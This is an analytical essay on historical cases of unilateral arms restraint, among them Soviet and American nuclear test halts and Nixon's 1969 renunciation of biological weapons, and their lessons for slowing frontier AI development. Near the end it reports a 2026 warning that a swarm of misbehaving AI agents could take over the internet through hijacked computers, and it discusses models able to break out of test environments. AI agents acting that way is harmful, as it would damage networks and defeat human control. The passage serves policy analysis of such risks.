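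The American pledge expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower then declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. On 31 August 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it exploded a bomb the next day. On 5 September, President John F. Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. In October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. A test series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers probably began work while the halt was still in force.

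The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of the halt to pressure on both sides to resume testing, but American officials remembered it as a Soviet betrayal. In December 1985, almost a quarter of a century later and under different leaders, the White House still cited the roughly 40 Soviet explosions of 1961 as a reason to distrust any moratorium (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1985).

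### Osgood's small steps and Kennedy's speech

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a scheme for reversing an arms race, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small conciliatory step, explains that it belongs to a series, and invites its rival to respond with a step it chooses. The state then carries out its own step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. The rival must be able to see the step, and the state must still be able to defend itself if the rival exploits it. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes a larger step next. If the rival takes advantage, the state responds firmly, but only enough to undo the gain.

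The first step in such a series proves very little about the state that takes it. As the Belfer Center notes, a state can reverse that step without major harm to its security, so an ambitious state could take it too. The later steps provide the evidence, because a state that only wanted its rival to relax would stop as the steps required greater sacrifices. By then, the rival would have lost only a little. Researchers have since made this reasoning more exact with formal models of trust.

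Kennedy tried something like this idea in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and went on testing underground, so it gave up little. The Soviet Union could easily check that Kennedy kept his word. Eight weeks later the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground. Waging Nonviolence (2013) attributes the treaty to Kennedy's steps, including the speech.

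In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted these months as a test of the theory behind schemes like Osgood's. Each side answered the other's gestures. According to the Belfer Center, both also reduced their production of nuclear material for weapons, their defence budgets and their troops in Central Europe. But many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than militarily, and neither government gave up any option it might want later. By autumn the exchange was slowing. In Etzioni's account, public hopes had risen further than the White House liked, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching.

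It is hard to know how much Kennedy's initiative contributed, because both governments already had strong reasons to want an agreement. The New York Review of Books gives more weight to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. The treaty also left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. According to the Hoover Institution, the two sides could not agree on inspections, and Moscow thought the West would have a technical advantage in testing underground. Testing moved underground, and by 1985 the two powers had carried out 925 such tests since the treaty, by an American research group's count in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

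### Gorbachev's halt and the charge of propaganda

The same research group had written to Moscow in January 1985 to propose that the Soviet Union stop testing. In April, a month after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader, the Soviet ambassador brought the group a favourable reply. On 29 July Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined.

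The White House responded the same day by inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test with their own instruments (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1985). Such a visit would have helped the two sides verify limits on the size of tests, but would not have stopped any tests.

Reagan (1985), in *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Reporters*, explained a week later why he would not join the halt. He said that the Soviet Union had just finished testing for its new SS-24 and SS-25 missiles, while the United States had not yet reached that stage with its comparable missile, the Midgetman, so a joint halt would prevent the Americans from catching up. He was willing to accept a permanent halt once the United States had completed its tests, though he could not say when that would be. He therefore wanted to time the halt to suit his own country's programme, which is what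 he accused Gorbachev of doing.

Others shared Reagan's suspicion. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* described the halt as a political stunt that began only after the Soviet Union had completed its tests for 1985. NATO also believed that the tests for the two missiles were finished, according to a British newsletter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, American officials also objected that they could not verify Soviet compliance and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to build new ones. They also considered tests necessary for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan.

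The complaint about timing can be put as a simple calculation. If a halt lasts H months and the state would not have tested for the first g months anyway, it gives up only

H − g months of testing,

or nothing if g is larger than H. Suppose that the Soviet laboratories needed six months to prepare their next series. The original halt of five months would then have cost them nothing. But Gorbachev extended it four times, once after an American test in April 1986 had given him an excuse to stop. By the time Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the halt had lasted almost 19 months, and on the same assumption the Soviet Union had lost 13 months of testing.

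The extensions should therefore have impressed Washington more than the original announcement did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader who sincerely wanted to end the arms race would begin such a halt with probability 0.9, and one who wanted only to embarrass the Americans would do so with probability 0.8. A rival that initially put the chance of sincerity at 0.3 would raise its estimate only to 0.33 when the halt began. If the sincere leader would then extend the halt for another year with probability 0.6 and the insincere one with probability 0.2, an extension would raise the estimate to 0.59.

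### What Soviet officials thought the halt cost

American analysts who monitored Soviet media for the government saw signs that the Soviet test halt was a real sacrifice. Their report of 20 August 1986, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *USSR* folder on Gorbachev's speeches, concluded that the latest extension of the halt was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in the West. But it also noted that Gorbachev was working hard to justify the halt at home. A general who spoke for the Soviet General Staff had told Hungarian radio that a country which stopped testing fell significantly behind one that continued. A well-known Soviet commentator had doubted on television that "our military comrades are happy about it". Moscow controlled the media and could have staged these complaints, but the CIA also had reports that some military and defence industry officials thought the halt harmed their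 interests, according to the National Security Archive's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987).

A secret Soviet memorandum supports both the American suspicion and the claim that the halt involved a sacrifice. On 8 December 1986, seven senior officials, including the heads of the KGB and the foreign and defence ministries, advised the Communist Party's leadership to prepare to resume testing. In *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986, Wilson Center Digital Archive), they wrote that the halt had been very valuable politically, but that the United States had carried out 23 tests in the meantime and abstaining any longer might harm Soviet security. They proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987 and testing no more often than before the halt, to keep the goodwill it had earned. They also recommended making the announcement on 11 or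 18 December, both Thursdays, because Western media gave their fullest analysis at the end of the week.

The Soviet government made the announcement on 18 December (Los Angeles Times, 1986). A leader who sincerely wanted a test ban would also have needed Western opinion on his side, so the government's concern for publicity does not show that the halt was insincere. But the political benefit made up for part of the military sacrifice, so an ambitious leader might have kept up the halt for longer than he would have without that benefit.

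### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In April 1986 Gorbachev asked visiting American congressmen why, if his proposals were propaganda, Washington did not "catch Gorbachev at his word", according to the National Security Archive. He had begun to make that easier with a letter to Reagan on 5 December 1985, in which he offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the Soviet halt to weapons tests. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the halt since July 1985, suddenly began listening, because the Soviet Union had refused for 25 years to let foreigners near its most sensitive military sites.

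Private scientists moved faster than the governments. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed an independent project to detect nuclear explosions. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall in *An appreciation* that the plan met strong opposition in the Politburo, the Party's top committee. Even so, by July 1986 American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

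Their instruments addressed a real technical dispute. Opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an underground explosion by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call this figure exaggerated and explain why recording higher frequencies helps detect tests. In September 1979, waves from a distant earthquake dominated an array's recording in Norway between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton produced a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. The team in Kazakhstan chose seismometers that could record such frequencies and placed the permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. The scientists later set off chemical explosions to measure how well the rock carried the signals.

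On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first recording from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House of Representatives. The House then voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union continued its own halt. The Senate did not agree, and Reagan never joined the Soviet halt. When Soviet testing was about to resume in February 1987, the Americans in Kazakhstan switched off their equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The project therefore provided better evidence of Soviet openness than of the ability to detect a hidden test.

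American officials changed their minds only after the halt was joined by a series of steps that they could check, several of which required the Soviet Union to give up far more than a pause in testing did. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, under a treaty that allowed inspections. In 1988 they measured each other's nuclear tests on site, much as Reagan had proposed, and Gorbachev announced the withdrawal of 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Von Hippel and colleagues give the seismic project much of the credit for reviving support in Congress for a test ban. They took part in the project, so they may overstate its influence, but the House did vote within a month of the team's arrival.

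### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. In normal circumstances, it would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, on its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later Gorbachev promised similar measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, reaffirmed and somewhat expanded the Soviet promises in January 1992.

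Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. The United States had built them mainly to offset the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, and the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had just dissolved. Bush's advisers also said he wanted to be seen leading the move towards disarmament. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that the American measures adopted proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

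Moscow might also lose control of its own weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking apart, and thousands of small, portable warheads were spread across it. If someone seized and used them, Americans could be among the victims. Bush therefore had good reason to make it easier for Gorbachev to collect the warheads, even if it meant giving up some American weapons. A government that feared an accident with a rival's AI would have a similar reason to offer the first concession.

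Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* describes Gorbachev as cautious but positive when Bush told him of the plan shortly before the announcement. Gorbachev had little time or money for an arms race, and Sokov and Potter think in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that saving money mattered even more to Moscow than to Washington. Partly because of these measures, the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016).

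American officials had planned all this in three weeks, whereas treaties often took years. To move that quickly, the two sides accepted promises that were not legally binding and included no inspections or data exchanges. They did agree in October to discuss each other's progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks*. Gorbachev also proposed a binding, mutually verifiable treaty, but Washington was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year.

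### Congress stops American nuclear tests

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. On 3 August 1992 the US Senate voted 68 to 26 to limit American testing. The amendment halted tests for nine months. For the next three and a quarter years it allowed up to 15 tests, only to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and after September 1996 it allowed none, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. Congress enforced these limits by barring the use of funds from any act to pay for a test that the amendment did not permit, according to the Congressional Record.

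President Bush opposed the limits but signed them into law on 2 October. In a statement that day, Bush (1992) called the section "highly objectionable", partly because it made American testing depend on what another country did. Congress had put the section in a budget law that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush praised the jobs the accelerator would bring, and a veto would have been awkward a month before an election.

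This is the closest precedent for a legislature restraining its own government's most dangerous technology against the president's wishes. Bush's successors would need new legislation to escape the limits, so a rival could learn a good deal about whether American restraint would last, though less about what Bush himself believed. The United States also made only a moderate sacrifice, since it had already carried out about a thousand tests and its main rival had stopped testing.

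Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, decided that the United States did not need the 15 tests the 1992 law allowed. The halt in testing helped negotiators complete the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty has never come into force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. The 1992 law lifts its final ban if a foreign state tests after September 1996, as India and Pakistan did in 1998. American restraint has still lasted for over three decades, though since 1998 it has probably been a matter of policy more than of that section of the law.

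Some Americans think Russia has exploited the halt in nuclear testing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that Russia has improved its weapons with very small nuclear tests, while the United States has not allowed itself any test that releases nuclear energy. It cites a 2020 State Department finding that Russian experiments had released some nuclear energy. Von Hippel and colleagues reply that Washington has never published evidence of Russian tests and that its seismic evidence about China is ambiguous. This dispute over tests too small to measure from abroad has weakened the oldest surviving halt. In autumn 2025 President Trump called for the United States to resume testing, though his energy secretary then said the country was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

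### The pledge on anti-satellite missiles

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer test missiles by destroying satellites. Such tests leave debris in orbit that can wreck other spacecraft, and a Russian test five months earlier had created more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. Other countries can see a destroyed satellite, so this pledge is easy to check.

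The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, and it kept both the missiles and the right to test them in ways that produce no debris. It also had more satellites than any other country, so it had the most to gain from clean orbits. An American government that wanted military dominance in space would gladly have made the same pledge, so Russia and China had little reason to take it as evidence of a different aim.

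On 7 December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all countries to make the same commitment not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The Arms Control Association's *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (2022) notes that the resolution is not legally binding. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. These three and the United States are the only countries that have demonstrated an anti-satellite missile. Russia and China preferred their own proposal for a treaty against weapons in space, and objected that the American text let countries keep developing and possessing anti-satellite missiles. The Secure World Foundation counted 37 countries that had made the pledge by October 2023, of which only the United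 States had demonstrated such a missile.

In August 1983, the Soviet Union stopped testing its anti-satellite weapons and proposed a treaty, according to Physics Today. Two years later, the United States destroyed a satellite with a missile.

### From test sites to data centres

A government that wanted to restrain AI could time its halt just as carefully. Suppose a company normally starts training its next model six months after it releases the last one. A four-month ban on new training, announced the day after a release, would not delay the next model's training, while a ten-month ban would delay it by four months. A rival would struggle to tell whether a ban had caused any delay, because companies keep their training schedules secret. The rival would find it much harder to dismiss a government that stopped a training run already under way.

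In the disputes over nuclear tests, both governments knew that nuclear weapons could destroy whole countries, so American officials asked only whether Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race or win it. Beijing has to ask the same about Washington and the AI race, and also whether Washington really believes AI could cause a catastrophe. A well-timed halt that reassured a nuclear rival might still leave an AI rival unsure whether AI is dangerous.

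| | Nuclear tests | Training frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can detect from abroad | Shock waves and radioactive debris | Buildings and power use, but not what the computers are doing |
| Who does the work | Government laboratories, at government test sites | Private companies, often with machines that could also serve customers |
| How a legislature can stop it | By refusing to pay | By forbidding companies to spend their own money on it |
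| What continues during a halt | Existing weapons stay in service | Existing models stay in use and can help design the next ones |

Verification is the largest practical difference. The American seismologists in Kazakhstan worked well outside the test site and learned nothing about how Soviet warheads were built. To tell whether a data centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions, an inspector would probably need equipment inside it, close to the company's most valuable secrets. AI is more like the biological research that President Richard Nixon restricted in 1969, which also takes place in ordinary buildings. Scientists from both countries could still begin as the NRDC and the Soviet Academy did with nuclear testing, by trying out monitoring equipment at one or two data centres before either government had agreed to any limit.

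Who owns a program affects both how hard it is to halt and how much halting it proves. Gorbachev could stop Soviet tests by ordering his own officials to stop them, and Congress could stop American ones by withholding money. Neither method would stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training a model with private funds. The US government would have to override the companies, their investors and probably some of their customers, and defend the decision in court. If it halted training long enough to set the companies back significantly, the Chinese government would have better evidence of American fear than any of these test halts could have given.

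## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking for anything in return. The halts in nuclear testing had left existing weapons in service, but this decision got rid of a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons and secretly built a programme to make them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes that programme as by far the largest ever.

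### Why Washington gave them up

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records Nixon's decision to renounce both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, destroy US stocks, and limit research to defence. The memorandum still allowed scientists to study how an attacker might use germs if planning a defence required it. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation, but in February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

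Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, had summarised the arguments that October. Germs could spread beyond their target, and their effects were hard to predict. They worked too slowly for retaliation in kind to be of much use, and they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except perhaps the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep only defensive research.

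The staff also noted that germ weapons were fairly cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them. A nuclear power had good reason to discourage a weapon that would let poorer countries threaten whole populations. *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, given to the Senate in 1974, said that a widely accepted ban could prevent "misguided competition" in such weapons.

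Nixon had political reasons too. Public criticism of the programme had grown during the Vietnam War, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). The day after the announcement, Nixon had his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tell White House staff that President Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this.

The decision also looked easy to reverse. *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, from October 1969, pointed out that the United States could quickly start making germs again if it retained its researchers and kept its existing plant ready. Giving up the stocks was also less of a sacrifice than it seemed, because germs decay. The military had been spending $800,000 a year to replace 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus that destroys crops.

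By 1972 the United States had destroyed its declared stocks, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax, while American and foreign journalists watched. It began converting laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the programme, to cancer research. In August 1972 it let a Soviet delegation visit the site, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, who complained that the visit was superficial. However, the CIA disobeyed Nixon's order and kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, as Senate investigators revealed in 1975.

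### A treaty without inspections

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

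Iklé admitted to the Senate that it would be hard to check whether closed societies were obeying the convention. He still wanted the United States to join, mainly because the weapons were of such doubtful use that the country would lose no worthwhile military option. He warned senators not to treat the convention as a precedent for limits on other weapons.

Attempts to add inspections to the convention have failed. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a monitoring protocol, doubting that its measures would catch cheats and fearing that they would expose defensive research and companies' secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought governments were unlikely to strengthen the convention soon.

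### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet programme began in 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making little progress. Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, said the military command considered closing it. Many generals thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

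According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), two men did the most to revive the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics. He reportedly said that the Party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted to save and expand it. Some time between 1969 and 1971, the leadership approved a much larger effort based on genetic engineering.

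Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise but answered to the military. Together with the defence, health and agriculture ministries, it ran 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were reserve factories that could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

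In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The accident made the US government suspicious, but it didn't get much better evidence until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet germ warfare institute, defected to Britain.

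American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up. After the Sverdlovsk accident, Gorbachev's predecessors had moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Gorbachev later let American seismologists into that republic, but their instruments could not have detected the anthrax production.

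Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. Russia agreed that September to open its military germ laboratories to visits, but talks on how to arrange them collapsed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

### What Soviet officials believed

Many people in the Soviet programme thought the Americans had hidden their programme instead of ending it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists, all of whom had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. It usually said that Washington had closed its military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but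 others may have believed them.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, was one who did. He recalls in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the United States had no hidden programme, because they saw the raw reports. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons, and Smirnov and Ovchinnikov needed the supposed American programme to justify their own. The documents that could show what the top leaders thought remain secret, and none of the scientists interviewed had the clearance to know.

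Some of the suspicion had a reasonable basis. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet journal would hardly have printed such an article without official approval, so Soviet officers probably assumed that the American government approved of it. Nixon's exception for defensive research also covered experiments that looked much like weapons work. Wampler thinks news of the CIA's secret collection probably helped motivate the Soviet programme too, but the news broke at least four years after the Soviet government had decided to expand it.

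### The double agent's messages

From 1965 the FBI and the army also fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. They continued after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to report that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of these messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. By then Moscow had made its decision or was about to.

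A secret report of this kind can easily outweigh a public display. Suppose a Soviet analyst thought it equally likely that Washington did or did not have a hidden programme. The analyst then saw the Americans destroy their stocks, which an honest government would do with probability 0.95 and a cheating one, for show, with probability 0.6. The analyst's estimate of the chance that there was no hidden programme would rise to about 61%. Suppose an agent then reported that a programme existed. Such a report might arrive with probability 0.3 if the programme was real but only 0.02 if it was not, since few analysts would expect a government to invent evidence that it was breaking its own promise. The estimated chance that there was no programme would then fall to about 10%.

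Experts disagree about how much the messages mattered. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that the deception may have spurred the Soviet effort. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists, concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He also notes that the messages do not appear in Soviet documents from 1986 to 1992, but documents written so much later are weak evidence about a decision made around 1970.

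### Would better proof have helped?

American restraint failed in two ways: many Soviet officials did not believe it was real, and the Soviet Union took advantage of it. If Moscow expanded its programme because it feared a secret American one, inspections might have prevented this. But if Moscow wanted a weapon that no enemy had or was ready for, proof that the Americans had disarmed would have made expansion more attractive. Zilinskas thinks the prospect of surprising the United States was crucial to the military argument for the programme.

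The secrecy of the Soviet programme suggests that fear of American germ weapons was not its main motive. If Moscow had mainly wanted to deter an American germ attack, it would have gained by letting Washington know it could respond in kind. It could have refused to sign the convention and kept its weapons openly, but it signed, and so could not use them as an open threat. Soviet intelligence also never found where the supposed American work was going on, yet the Soviet programme continued for two decades.

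China was another motive for the Soviet program, and American restraint could not remove it. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that China was the intended target. Soviet aircraft could not carry germ weapons to the United States, except to Alaska.

Biological weapons had little military value, which made it easy for Nixon to give them up but also made his decision weak evidence of peaceful intentions. An American government bent on dominating the Soviet Union would also have dropped a weapon that its own experts thought useless. Their low value should still have made it easier to believe that the Americans had really stopped, because a useless weapon is hardly worth hiding. But a rival would accept this reasoning only if it agreed that the weapon was useless. Smirnov thought biological weapons were valuable,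 and to anyone who shared his view, it made little sense for the Americans to give them up.

The American reasoning may have been more persuasive than the renunciation itself. According to Zilinskas, the American judgement that biological weapons had little military use may have strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted to close their own programme. Those officials could argue for closure without trusting Nixon, but they lost the argument.

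AI restraint could face the same difficulty. A government that expects to lose control of a powerful model gives up little by not building it, but a rival that expects the model to work sees an enormous sacrifice and may conclude that the government is secretly building it. Evidence that the model is dangerous could persuade the rival more than further proof that the government is sincere.

### Restraint that pays without being believed

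Nixon's decision could be worthwhile for the United States even if nobody in Moscow believed it. Let B be the benefit a state gets from restraint however its rival responds, v the value of what it gives up, and e the extra harm the rival can do because of the restraint. Restraint then pays whenever

B > v + e.

Whether the rival believes the state doesn't directly affect this comparison, although it may affect e. In 1969 American officials thought v was close to zero and e was small, because they relied on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack and did not expect American biological weapons to add much. The benefits of renunciation included less criticism at home and abroad, lower spending, and a better chance of keeping other countries from acquiring the weapons. By 1974, 110 countries had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

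Officials made this judgement without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been badly prepared for attacks with some of the Soviet germs, so e may have been larger than Washington assumed. But keeping American germ weapons would not have made anyone immune to those germs. Better intelligence and stronger defences would have helped more, and Nixon's order allowed both.

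### Is there anything as cheap to give up in AI?

Iklé's main argument does not apply to frontier AI as a whole. No defence ministry thinks the best models are useless, and companies earn billions of dollars from them. A government with nuclear weapons could do without biological ones, but it has no comparable substitute for advanced AI, and giving up AI would hand a rival a much larger advantage.

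Some uses of AI would be much easier to renounce. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader had much reason to want a machine to make that decision, so the agreement is weak evidence of how much either government fears AI. It is still useful if it makes an accidental war less likely.

AI agents that spread on their own through an enemy's networks are probably the closest equivalent to germ weapons, because the attacker could not be sure of confining them and they might spread back to damage its own hospitals and banks. The United States and China have other ways to break into networks, so either could promise never to release such agents and lose fairly little. An ambitious government might make the same promise simply to protect itself.

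Such a promise would be even harder to check than the promise about germs. A government would want to keep building these agents in closed laboratories to learn how to stop them, and Nixon's order allowed similar research on how an attacker might use germs. A foreign inspector who found one there could not easily tell whether it was meant for defence or attack.

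## Slowing AI development alone

Nixon could give up germ weapons because his advisers thought them nearly useless. A government that slowed its own frontier AI development would give up something that both it and its rival badly want, so the sacrifice would be much better proof of fear. If the United States stopped training new models for three months, Beijing would have its best evidence yet that Washington feared an AI catastrophe, but it would also have three months to catch up.

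A rival could believe that the other government is terrified of AI and still decide to race ahead while that government hesitates. The worked example assumed instead that a rival slows down once it is convinced. But the more a government slows its own AI development to prove its fear, the more the rival can gain by not slowing down too.

### The call to slow down

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that the leading companies were not acting responsibly, according to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Staff at several of those companies had already signed an open letter asking for ways to control the pace of development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that its signatories included Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's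 chief strategy officer.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

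Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. The essay argues that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. It proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

| Step | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic immediately, and other companies if governments require it | Let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's |
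| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments together with China and other authoritarian states | Agree on whatever limits they can verify |

*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the details. The evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from redactions for reasons such as security and confidentiality. In the second step, a model that could break out of common test environments would need certified safety properties before release. Amodei ranks four possible agreements with China by difficulty. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, and testing models through a global standards body possible but hard to enforce. He thinks a speed limit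 on AI that improves itself, modelled on the American-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s, is only just possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

Anthropic promised to take only one step alone, which was to let the evaluators in, and that need not slow it down. It would wait for other American companies, and probably for the government, before actually slowing down, because competitors that agree to limit their products can break antitrust law.

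### Keeping chips from China

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. According to Parekh's summary of his essay, he wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He also wants a crackdown on smuggling, renting chips remotely, stealing model weights and *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. He has a window of three to five years in mind.

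Asking for controls on chips makes sense as a way to protect a slowdown from exploitation, but it doesn't show that the person asking fears AI catastrophe. An American company that cared only about winning would ask for the same controls. Anthropic held this position before Amodei called for slowing down. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

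In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China expected that outcome, it could reasonably see the proposed slowdown as a pause for the United States to secure its lead.

### Agreement in the industry, refusal in Washington

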